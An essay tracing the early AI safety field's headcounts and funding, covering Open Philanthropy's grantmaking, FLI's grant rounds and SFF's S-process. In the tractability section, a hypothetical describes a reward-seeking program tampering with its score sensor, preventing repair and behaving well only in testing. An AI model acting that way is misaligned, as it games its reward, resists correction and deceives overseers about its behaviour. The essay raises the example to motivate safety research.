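80,000 Hours estimated from a 2019 survey of effective altruists that about 430 people were working on AI. The survey asked which problems respondents were working on, and AI received 18 per cent of the answers from the most engaged group. The author multiplied this share by the group's estimated size, roughly 2,300. According to a correction from October 2021, 2,300 was the number in the top two levels of engagement, not the top level alone. The 430 therefore describes a wider group than the article first claimed, and it would include organisers and students as well as researchers. The author also valued each person's labour at $100,000 a year, which made their combined labour worth about as much as the $40 million in grants, but warned that this figure could easily be wrong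 by a factor of ten.

McAleese counted the people at each organisation using staff pages, enquiries to employees, author lists on published work and LinkedIn, in that order of trust. The September 2022 list, as later revised, has 277 full-time technical researchers and 86 people in policy, strategy and similar work. McAleese rounded these up to 300 and 100, reasoning that the list had probably missed some groups.

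The largest entry on the technical side is a group of 80 people, including independent researchers, doctoral students and people on training programmes. McAleese found them by going through the authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for this research, and removing those who worked at an organisation already on the list. The figures for organisations changed considerably as readers sent corrections. The estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind each rose from 5 to 10 in the comments and are 20 in the final table. A reader who knew the policy groups thought that about 55 was a better figure than 93 for the non-technical side.

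McAleese estimated the number of technical researchers at 99 to 558, adding up the lowest guess for each group to get the bottom of the range and the highest to get the top. This range would be too wide if the errors were independent, since some guesses would be too high and others too low. But a mistake about what counts as AI safety would push every guess the same way, and the range does not cover that.

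Almost all of this describes 2022, just before attention returned. Six of the groups, with 40 of the researchers, started that year. To estimate earlier years, McAleese assumed that each group grew in a straight line from zero researchers at its founding to its 2022 size. Applied to the listed groups and founding dates, this method gives about 25 technical researchers in 2016, 80 in 2019 and 137 in 2021. The 2016 estimate is too high compared with Farquhar's figures for the end of that year. It gives DeepMind eight researchers and MIRI eleven, while Farquhar had three or four at DeepMind and seven at MIRI. For 2020, the method gives about twice the figure in Vox.

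McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) repeats the exercise and finds about 600 people in technical work and 500 in other work, 1,100 in all. It is a better guide to 2025 than to 2016–2021 because it lists only one size for each organisation. Applying that size to every year since the organisation was founded gives 108 technical researchers for 2016, including 30 at DeepMind, and 264 for 2021. The 2016 figure would seem far too high to almost anyone who worked in the field then.

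### What the headcounts leave out

A reader who does technical safety research at a university objected that the 2025 figures count "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", although many people who do such work are employed elsewhere. McAleese accepted the point. For example, a researcher who divides the week between testing language models and trying to improve their behaviour does not appear on the list. McAleese had found the organisations partly with an AI search tool, and readers named whole areas that it had missed, including Chinese research institutes.

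The estimates also overcount some groups. The 2025 list gives 25 people to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of very advanced AI. McAleese also included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work mainly on present harms. In 2022 a reader made a similar complaint about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy group that McAleese counted as ten researchers.

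The other weak point is the count of company staff. In the comments on Muehlhauser (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought that the 2025 count included too few company staff and missed academics doing relevant work. A reader had extended the trend to about 1,400 people by May 2026, and the grantmaker expected the true number to be higher. Another estimate for 2022, from 80,000 Hours, was about 300 people. According to a comment under McAleese, the database behind it had similar gaps, omitting several well-known research groups and some of the field's leading mentors. 80,000 Hours gave a range of 100 to 1,500, which seems about right for data of that quality.

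Gavin Leech went further in 2020, arguing that universities employ so many computer scientists on related subjects, such as making AI systems robust or their decisions easier to inspect, that they contribute a lot to AI safety even after a steep discount for work that helps only indirectly. He estimated that this contribution was roughly the same size as that of effective altruists.

The estimate depends on what share of academic work is counted as helping to prevent a catastrophe. If 10,000 academics work on such subjects and 1 per cent of their effort helps, that equals 100 full-time researchers, about as many as the dedicated field had in 2020. If the share is 0.1 per cent, it equals ten. Nobody has a good way of measuring the share, and people who think the danger comes from machines quite unlike those of 2020 will put it very low.

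Leech's argument matters for judging how important the donors were to the subject as a whole. If ordinary computer science was doing half the work, a collapse in grants would have done less damage than the dedicated researchers feared. The argument matters much less for judging whether the grants kept a core of people together, because others paid the academics Leech had in mind, and those academics would mostly have done the same research anyway. The narrower counts are the right ones for that question, though they don't include everyone whose work was useful.

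### The estimates side by side

The table lists each year's figures and how they were made. Grilo's funding figures are in 2020 dollars and come from a fitted line, so the actual awards in any one year may have been far higher or lower. The larger headcounts come from applying McAleese's straight-line rule to the 2022 list of groups.

| Year | Money | Method | Technical researchers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
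| 2014 | $1.75m | Farquhar: spending at FHI and MIRI | no estimate | |
| 2015 | $3.28m | Farquhar: spending, with companies | no estimate | |
| 2016 | $6.56m | Farquhar: spending, with companies | about 25 | McAleese: straight-line rule |
| 2017 | $10.5m | Farquhar: forecast of spending, with companies | about 30 | Todd's recollection |
| | about $22m | Grilo: trend in Open Philanthropy's awards | about 40 | McAleese: straight-line rule |
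| 2018 | about $31m | Grilo: trend in Open Philanthropy's awards | about 54 | McAleese: straight-line rule |
| 2019 | about $40m | 80,000 Hours: average awards for 2017–2019, plus a guess for other donors | about 80 | McAleese: straight-line rule |
| 2020 | about $50m | Grilo: trend in Open Philanthropy's awards | about 50 | Vox |
| | | | about 107 | McAleese: straight-line rule |
| 2021 | about $59m | Grilo: trend in Open Philanthropy's awards | fewer than 100 | a presentation |
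| | | | about 137 | McAleese: straight-line rule |

These figures show both money and people increasing in every year of the trough, but the steady growth is an artefact of the methods, because a fitted line and a straight-line rule cannot produce a bad year. The grants that supported FHI and the FLI teams ended in 2018, and Farquhar had thought a bad year quite possible, warning of a potential "funding cliff". None of these estimates is detailed enough to show whether individual groups had a sharp drop in funding, but large new awards from Open Philanthropy kept the total up.

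The table's funding and headcount estimates are also hard to reconcile. In 2019 there was about $40 million for perhaps 80 technical researchers, some of whom were on company payrolls. That is $500,000 or more per researcher, compared with $250,000 at MIRI in 2016. Some of the difference is explained by spending on policy staff, students and administrators, money promised to recipients but not yet spent, and money for organisations such as OpenAI that did a great deal besides safety. The headcounts are probably also too low.

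### The scale in 2025 and 2026

The sums have since grown much larger. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave over $400 million for AI safety in 2025. The figure came from Coefficient Giving, which 80,000 Hours discloses is its main funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, puts the total at about $400 million, based on the 226 grants that Coefficient Giving has made public, but its compiler did not know how much more the grantmaker gave privately. Muehlhauser, who manages AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, expected to move about $1 billion in 2026 from Good Ventures alone.

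The bulletin's figures for all listed donors total about $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Some money is counted twice, because a donor gives to an intermediary that is also on the list. Several of the 2026 figures are extrapolations. For example, the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, is twice the amount it moved in the first half of the year.

Forecasters in 2022 expected far less. Grilo's line projected $105 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected $70 million. At $1 billion a year, Coefficient Giving would give away in about two weeks what 80,000 Hours estimated for all effective altruist donors in 2019, and in under three days what Farquhar counted for the whole field in 2016.

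## How Open Philanthropy decided what to fund

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007 and remained unconvinced for about seven years. He described his change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published in September 2016. Most of the field's funding during the trough followed from that change. He had designed the organisation to give great weight to a few people's judgement, and he compared it to an investment firm, where a change in how the leaders see the world can change what the firm buys.

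### From sceptic to donor

Karnofsky found the subject fascinating from the start, but he was put off because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's view of it. He assumed that such an important subject must have experts, and that they had strong objections but could not be bothered to spell them out. By 2012 he thought he had identified the main objection. MIRI expected powerful AI to be an agent, which chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Karnofsky thought engineers might instead build tools that work out an answer and leave people to act on it, as a route planner does.

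In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing it. Open Philanthropy began a short investigation in January 2014, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later that year. Karnofsky had skimmed the book beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, because it made much the same case that MIRI had been making without success. But several public figures praised it, Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher raise his objection about tools. He gave up what remained of his old view after reports from FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

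Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field had real expertise on AI risk, so he could infer nothing from experts' silence. The correction was fair, but it removed the one outside check he had been using. He now thought that nobody had clearly thought more about the question than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, who were already convinced. He also decided to require less evidence before concluding that people had ignored a strange idea rather than found a flaw in it.

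### The first grant

Open Philanthropy committed money to AI risk before it published its full case for doing so. FLI had received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, but it could spend only $6 million of Musk's gift in that grant round. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei and concluded that FLI would have to reject some promising ones. Around May 2015, staff told FLI to expect at least $1 million. In late June they attended the review panel's meeting and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

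Part of the difficulty was that FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so every one- or two-year project it chose left money unspent in a later year. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such rule, so it could cover the shorter projects. Staff also suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed.

Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of the grant that FLI's round would very likely not have funded the extra proposals without it, but that it was fairly likely some applicants would have found money elsewhere. Staff did not see this as a major problem. They also wanted the round as a whole to succeed, because a good researcher who applied and got nothing might never return to the subject.

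Open Philanthropy staff openly acknowledged problems with the process. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was raising money from Open Philanthropy while advising it on the quality of the proposals, and staff found fewer very strong ones than FLI had estimated. FLI had also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did disappear between the two rounds. Staff suspected that the small sums were partly to blame, and that this might be why deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent excitement about AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

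The grant took a great deal of staff time for its size, and afterwards Open Philanthropy raised the priority of AI risk. It described the cause report it published that August as a shallow investigation. In the report, staff acknowledged that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that other people might do all the important work once the danger was easier to understand. But they thought a research community might take years to build, so somebody had to start before the need was obvious.

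### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists judge any cause by three tests, which Open Philanthropy called importance, neglectedness and tractability. In May 2016 Karnofsky applied them to AI in a post for Open Philanthropy and called the cause an "outstanding philanthropic opportunity".

Karnofsky's case for the importance of AI risk depended on a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that could only read papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation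 would produce an estimate of at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1 per cent.

Holden Karnofsky had looked at surveys of AI researchers. In the one he found most useful, the median answer for when there would be a 10 per cent chance of machines that could do most human jobs was 2024, and the mean was 2034. But he believed that the respondents had answered without much thought, and he put more weight on long conversations with Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three young researchers who were also close friends of his. He warned that they were not a representative sample. He also said that he could not share everything behind his view, so outsiders could not properly check the forecast behind the priority. Without that forecast, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a less urgent one.

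A 10 per cent chance of transformative AI was enough because the stakes were so high. Open Philanthropy valued its most ambitious scenarios for American policy at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought transformative AI mattered so much more that it still came out ahead after a tenfold discount. He did not give a probability that transformative AI would lead to disaster. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would take precautions, and he expected AI to do more good than harm overall.

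Open Philanthropy could accept odds like these because of an approach it called hits-based giving, in which the donor expects many grants to achieve little and hopes a few successes will justify the rest. For example, ten grants of $1 million are a good use of money even if nine fail, provided the tenth does more good than $10 million would have done elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy considered how neglected a cause was because, where many donors are already active, the best projects are probably funded and a new donor's money goes to weaker ones. In 2015 Karnofsky worried that the publicity that had convinced him had also convinced other donors, and that the opportunity was disappearing just as he noticed it. By May 2016 he knew of no other private donor as large as Musk, who had turned to OpenAI. A year later Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reported in a talk to effective altruists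 that few other funders had appeared (Dewey 2017, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*).

Tractability was the weak point in the case for funding AI risk work. Karnofsky had long suspected that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. The 20-year forecast weakened this objection, and his advisers persuaded him that some problems were already worth studying. For example, a program that learns by collecting rewards, such as points in a video game, might one day learn to tamper with the sensor that reports its score and to stop anyone from repairing it. It might still behave perfectly in testing, before it had learned enough to do this.

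His other answer was that providing "steady, long-term support" while fields and institutions grow is one of the things philanthropy is best placed to do. Even if the early research proved useless, there would be more people who understood both machine learning and its dangers.

### The doubts Karnofsky listed

Karnofsky ended the May post with a list of reservations. One was that he might be in an "echo chamber", with his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing each other's views and his own. To test this, staff asked 35 AI researchers whom they did not know well for a conversation, deliberately including likely critics, and had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. However, a few well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the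 question. Karnofsky had learned not to read such researchers' silence as disagreement, but their friendly response to his plans was also weak evidence that he was right.

Karnofsky also feared the work might be futile. Transformative AI could easily be more than 100 years away, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent. The well-funded AI laboratories might do everything useful themselves, making Open Philanthropy's grants unnecessary. Karnofsky did not claim to have answered these points. He thought a donor in his position should take big risks and that this one was worth taking.

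### Why staff time ran out before money

Open Philanthropy's large commitment to AI in 2016 was mainly of staff time. According to its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, another senior member of staff, would each give it significant time. The organisation expected to recommend at least $10 million each for criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, but stated no such expectation for AI.

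Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy had more money than its staff could give away, and that AI offered few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones that staff could assess quickly. Few organisations were already working on the risk, and most of them had little contact with mainstream machine learning. The researchers Open Philanthropy most wanted were professors who had never considered the subject and had no proposal to send. Dewey therefore built academic grants on personal relationships. He and his colleagues talked at length with professors and students about where their interests overlapped with Open Philanthropy's, and sometimes paid for this stage with a small planning grant.

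Open Philanthropy's process was slow and favoured people whom staff could meet and get on with. The shortage of grantmakers also continued after the dip in spending ended. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2020 that yearly spending on AI governance fluctuated with the staff time available and the opportunities that arose. In 2026 he still described AI safety as short of grantmakers.

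### How a grant was made

Each grant had an investigator, a staff member who looked into it and made the case for it. For technical work, staff also relied on advisers such as Amodei, because Karnofsky thought AI researchers were best placed to judge which problems were promising. He said Open Philanthropy would not have joined FLI's 2015 round if its non-technical staff had needed to choose the recipients. Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and Good Ventures usually paid them.

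Some grants paid for a particular project. Others were general support, though Open Philanthropy could still have a particular use in mind. When it recommended $100,000 in general support for FLI, with Beckstead as investigator, it expected FLI to spend most of the money on running another call for research proposals.

Many grants lasted two or three years and led to another. FLI received one every year from 2015 to 2018. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how governments and companies should handle AI, received support in May 2020, and Open Philanthropy then recommended a further $2,537,600 over two years. When Open Philanthropy wanted to stop funding an organisation, it could make an exit grant, a last payment that gives the organisation time to find other donors or wind down. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, received an exit grant of $1,866,559 after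 the trough, which Open Philanthropy expected to cover about a year of the center's running costs.

In 2021 staff tried a less personal approach, an open call for alignment research. In a draft of the call, Open Philanthropy invited anyone, inside or outside universities, to apply for up to $750,000 over at most two years. It would not renew these grants, but it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger ones. According to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), it awarded $14,459,002 to a group of alignment projects in April 2022, apparently as a result of the call.

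Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy usually published a detailed account of each grant, so outsiders could follow its early decisions quite closely. After that it wrote at length about only some grants, which left outsiders with much less information for judging the later, larger ones. Grantees typically read the page about their grant before publication, but the page could still be critical. FLI's staff, for example, had read the 2015 page that complained about FLI.

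### What the staff learned from older fields

Open Philanthropy also studied how earlier donors had helped new fields grow. Muehlhauser (2017) chose the cases in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* partly for their resemblance to AI safety in 2016. His main finding was that donors had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these methods often work.

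Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics. In the 1960s heart transplants and medical scandals raised moral questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions, and foundations paid for their first institutes. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had already studied the issues. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984 the share that required one was 84 per cent. He estimated that donors achieved this with $10 million to $20 million. He thought the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but he was not sure, and he stressed that the donors had been lucky.

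The parallel with AI safety is that a small group prepares while the established profession pays little attention, then becomes the authority when an emergency comes. But Muehlhauser relied on a few published histories, and people tend to write histories of fields that succeeded. He did examine two fields that had stayed small, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines). Advocates of both sought press coverage before doing much technical work, and were rude about the neighbouring sciences.

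Scientists in neighbouring fields retaliated. By one cryonicist's account, established cryobiologists kept cryonicists out of their professional societies, urged a California board to investigate them and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether these quarrels had made any difference, and admitted that both fields might have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

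### Why Open Philanthropy avoided publicity

Karnofsky had reached a similar view of publicity a year earlier. He thought that efforts to publicize AI risk had already led to crude and inaccurate coverage, and that more publicity could bring regulation too early. Early regulation might slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. AI researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the danger. He also worried about paying people to think about misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible.

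Open Philanthropy's staff chose not to try to alarm the public about AI risk between 2016 and 2021, although they were in a better position to pay for a campaign than anyone else in the field. They did publish their reasoning and the names of their grantees. Their choice probably does not explain much of the lack of public alarm in those years, since Musk and others kept issuing warnings regardless of what Open Philanthropy did.

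Muehlhauser explained this caution in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, his 2020 review of Open Philanthropy's grants for work on policies and institutions. A $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise no effect, does 40 units of good on average. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20, and each unit of good costs twice as much. Hits-based giving can succeed despite many failures, but only if the failures are harmless. In AI governance, Muehlhauser often could not tell whether reaching a goal would help or hurt. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or they might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead.

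He therefore favoured research, training and advice to governments over campaigning for particular laws. His model was a 1991 study of Soviet nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded it, and Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to brief two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. That year the senators introduced a law to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons, and by 2013 the resulting programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. The study is a good example of influence without a public campaign, but the senators already knew there was a problem because the collapse of the Soviet Union was major news, whereas few politicians in 2016 thought AI was a problem.

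The best evidence against the policy is Karnofsky's change of mind. MIRI had argued its case to him for years without persuading him, and he came round after a widely publicised book and a conference that led to an open letter. The same attention brought Musk's $10 million and the many applications to FLI. A donor who had applied Karnofsky's later caution in 2014 might have advised against much of this.

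Avoiding publicity also made it less likely that other donors would join in. Open Philanthropy looked for neglected causes but did little to make this one better known to the public, so it is not surprising that Dewey still found AI risk neglected a year later. The environmental and animal movements in Muehlhauser's history grew another way, relying on many small donors rather than a few large ones. He noted that much of their work brings no material benefit to its funders. In this respect AI safety resembles them more than it resembles neoliberalism, another successful movement in his history, which spread through decades of patient work with academics but also had the backing of big business.

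The irritation of Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni at talk of catastrophe suggests that the fear of hostile researchers had some basis. But the 25 conversations had turned up little hostility, and the cryonics story is weak evidence. The danger of early regulation was also less clear than Karnofsky's warnings imply. In the 2015 cause report, staff had guessed that thoughtful work on policy would make bad regulation less likely, and by May 2016 Karnofsky thought that existing publicity had already made hasty rules a real possibility. Both points favored more public discussion, provided it was careful, and Karnofsky did say that he might fund institutions to provide it. Avoiding sensational claims was sensible, but the case for leaving the wider public out of the discussion was much weaker.

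### The yearly totals

The table extends Grilo's trend line for Open Philanthropy's awards, in 2020 dollars, back to 2015. It also shows the number of grants that Muehlhauser listed in 2020 as at least partly for AI governance.

| Year | Trend in all awards for AI risk | Grants at least partly for governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about $3m | 1 |
| 2016 | about $12m | 4 |
| 2017 | about $22m | 6 |
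| 2018 | about $31m | 7 |
| 2019 | about $40m | 2 |
| 2020 | about $50m | 17 |
| 2021 | about $59m | list ends in 2020 |

Grilo's statistics imply that the actual totals typically differed from the trend by more than $20 million. In 2017, for example, the award to OpenAI alone exceeded the trend figure for all awards. The number of governance grants also doesn't show how much money was awarded, since only two date from 2019 and one of those went to an entire new research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

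## Smaller donors and how their money was shared out

Open Philanthropy's choices depended on the judgement of a few staff and advisers. Other donors, usually with less money, chose in different ways. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked academics to review proposals. Jaan Tallinn used a computer program to combine several people's opinions. The Long-Term Future Fund had a small committee read applications, many from individuals. These differences mattered to anyone whom Open Philanthropy's staff had turned down or never met.

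### Peer review at the Future of Life Institute

In 2015 FLI chose its grants much as a government science agency would, with experts judging short proposals first and full ones later. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), the largest award, $1.5 million, went to a new Oxford–Cambridge centre for studying AI policy. Among the other winners, Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, listed three projects on how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, one on making AI systems explain their decisions, one on the economic effects of AI and one on keeping weapons under human control.

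Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the round a year and a half into the projects. Staff thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the round. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway, so perhaps a fifth of the awards made little difference to the work done. The staff had not examined the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements.

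The staff also noticed how little money each project had. Many ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than the staff expected a single graduate student to cost. FLI paid the grants in one-year instalments, which made it harder for researchers to plan and hire. The staff had also become more worried that some applicants would describe their existing research as AI safety without changing it.

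According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), more groups and funders had entered AI safety since 2015, but many of them worked on the near-term problems of existing systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) therefore limited its 2018 round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. It wanted proposals too speculative or long-term for the usual science agencies, and it did not require academic credentials from applicants. It told them that it would reject any attempt at "fishing for money".

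In 2018, the Future of Life Institute received applications from 181 teams asking for $47 million and gave $2 million to ten of them, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). That is about one team in 18, compared with one in eight in 2015. According to Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018), the two largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's programme on the governance of AI and to Marcus Hutter in Australia for a mathematical study of how to control a very general AI. The smallest, $78,289, went to James Miller at Smith College in Massachusetts. A team at Teesside University in England received $224,747 to study when rival developers would keep to safety agreements during a race.

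The two rounds used about $8 million of Musk's $10 million. FLI had planned in 2015 to put the $4 million left after the first round into whichever areas looked most promising, but the second round came to half that. The rounds were three years apart, and researchers who needed money in between had to look elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy influenced the 2015 round through the review panel as well as through the $1.2 million it contributed. Its adviser Dario Amodei sat on the panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second stage. Ten of them did, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, without being certain, that those ten would have dropped out without his support.

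### Tallinn's gifts and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Tallinn's early giving was more personal. He helped found some of the organisations he supported and knew the people at others. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traced Tallinn's concern about AI to his time as an early investor in DeepMind and reported that his wealth was estimated at $900 million in 2019, most of it in cryptocurrency.

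Tallinn sometimes paid for work that most donors in this field would have left to industry. In January 2018 he gave cryptocurrency then worth about $434,000 (350 ether) to Faculty AI, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. In March 2020 he gave it another $316,000 or so (50 bitcoins). The money was for research on making current systems fair, private and easier to understand. Tallinn argued that being able to see why a system acted as it did would also make people safer with a system cleverer than themselves. His investment company owned just under 9 per cent of Faculty.

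In 2017 Andrew Critch, a mathematician, founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) to give university researchers administrative and technical help more quickly than their universities could. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme that December. In January 2018 BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to help it buy a permanent venue. BERI also made smaller grants to MIRI, FLI and an academic conference on AI and ethics, and invited individuals to apply for money for their own projects.

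Tallinn had let the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) choose recipients while BERI was itself seeking grants. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) records an award of $403,890 to BERI, mainly for its staff and its work with CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

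### The S-process

In 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) took over much of BERI's grantmaking, again largely with Tallinn's money. It used the S-process (short for "simulation process"), which lets a donor rely on several people's judgement without requiring them to agree.

The donor first chooses a group of recommenders, six in each of the 2019 and 2021 rounds described here. Each recommender reads the applications and enters figures for how much good each extra dollar to an applicant would do. That value usually falls as the grant grows, because the first dollars pay for what the applicant needs most, and it reaches zero when the applicant has no use for more. By 2021 recommenders set three numbers for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.

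The donor enters similar figures for the recommenders, stating how much to value each extra dollar each one directs. The program uses these to give every recommender a budget. It then simulates them taking turns placing $1,000 at a time wherever it would do the most good by their own figures, given what each applicant has already received from everyone. The recommenders meet several times to discuss the applicants they disagree about most, and change their figures as they learn more. Finally, the donor reviews the result and can change it.

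Suppose a donor has $100,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $50,000. The two applicants are a research lab that could use $100,000 and a summer camp that could use $40,000. The table shows the value, in arbitrary units, that each recommender puts on the first dollar given to each applicant. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the amount the applicant could use.

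| Value of the first dollar | Lab (could use $100,000) | Camp (could use $40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 |

Ana puts her first $1,000 into the lab and Ben puts his into the camp. After ten such turns, each applicant has $10,000. The lab has now received a tenth of what it could use, so Ben's figure for it has dropped by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5. The camp has received a quarter of what it could use, so his figure for it has dropped by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5, and he no longer prefers either one.

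From then on Ben divides his money evenly, giving each applicant $20,000 of his remaining $40,000. A dollar to the camp lowers his figure for the camp three times as much as a dollar to the lab lowers his figure for the lab, but the lab is also getting all of Ana's money, so an even split keeps the two figures level. Ana never switches, because even at the end she values another dollar for the lab at 3, and she never values one for the camp above 1. The lab finishes with $70,000 and the camp with $30,000.

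If a single recommender had used the average of Ana's and Ben's figures, the camp would have received only about $21,500, and Ana alone would have given it $8,000. It received more because one recommender was keen on it and had money to direct. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) says this is deliberate, and that the system generally favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone is excited about.

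Now suppose that Ana persuades Ben in a meeting that the camp is only half as good as he thought, and he lowers the value he gives its first dollar from 6 to 3. Its grant falls only from $30,000 to $24,000, because by then the lab has so much money that another dollar there does little good. If instead the donor trusts Ana more and lets Ben direct only $20,000, the camp's grant falls further, from $30,000 to $15,000.

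The method also rewards applicants who ask for a lot. If the camp convinces Ben that it could use $80,000 instead of $40,000, his figure for it falls half as fast and its grant rises to $48,000, even though he values its first dollar no more highly. Recommenders can guard against this by doubting applicants' claims, but an honest applicant with modest plans is still at a disadvantage.

### What the S-process funded

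Tallinn and SFF together gave about $2 million in the round at the end of 2019. The Longevity Research Institute, which worked on ageing, received the most, at $300,000. Ought, a nonprofit that studied how AI could help people reason, received $250,000, and a group that taught meditation received $100,000. SFF's aim of "survival and flourishing" was broader than AI safety, so its totals overstate how much it spent on AI safety.

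SFF's rounds totalled $2 million in 2019, $5 million in 2020 and $20 million in 2021, according to a copy of its home page kept by Longterm Wiki. The 2021 total was about a third of the $59 million that Grilo's trend line gives for Open Philanthropy's AI risk awards that year, up from about a twentieth in 2019. Tallinn supplied roughly 95 per cent of the money in the two 2021 rounds, and most of the rest came from Jed McCaleb, also a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and from the Casey and Family Foundation.

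In the first of those rounds, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), Tallinn's largest grants were $1,207,000 to CFAR, $1,055,000 to LessWrong (a website for discussing AI and reasoning), and $1,013,000 to Alpenglow (a British policy group). He also gave $1 million to David Krueger's new research group at Cambridge and $898,000 to support Critch at Berkeley. Applicants had much better odds than in FLI's 2018 competition. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) encouraged applications for the year's second round because the acceptance rate was relatively high.

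Several recommenders worked for the kind of organisation that applied. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, took part in the late 2019 round and both 2021 rounds. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, took part in the first 2021 round, when AI Impacts received $303,000. In the second 2021 round, recommenders had to declare conflicts of interest, and those with one could answer questions about the applicant but not direct money to it. This stopped recommenders from funding their own organisations, but recommenders without a declared conflict were still judging the work of colleagues.

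The public record was incomplete. In the 2019 round and the first round of 2021, any recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, which kept the grant off the published list but did not stop the donor from making it. Some recommenders also chose to stay anonymous.

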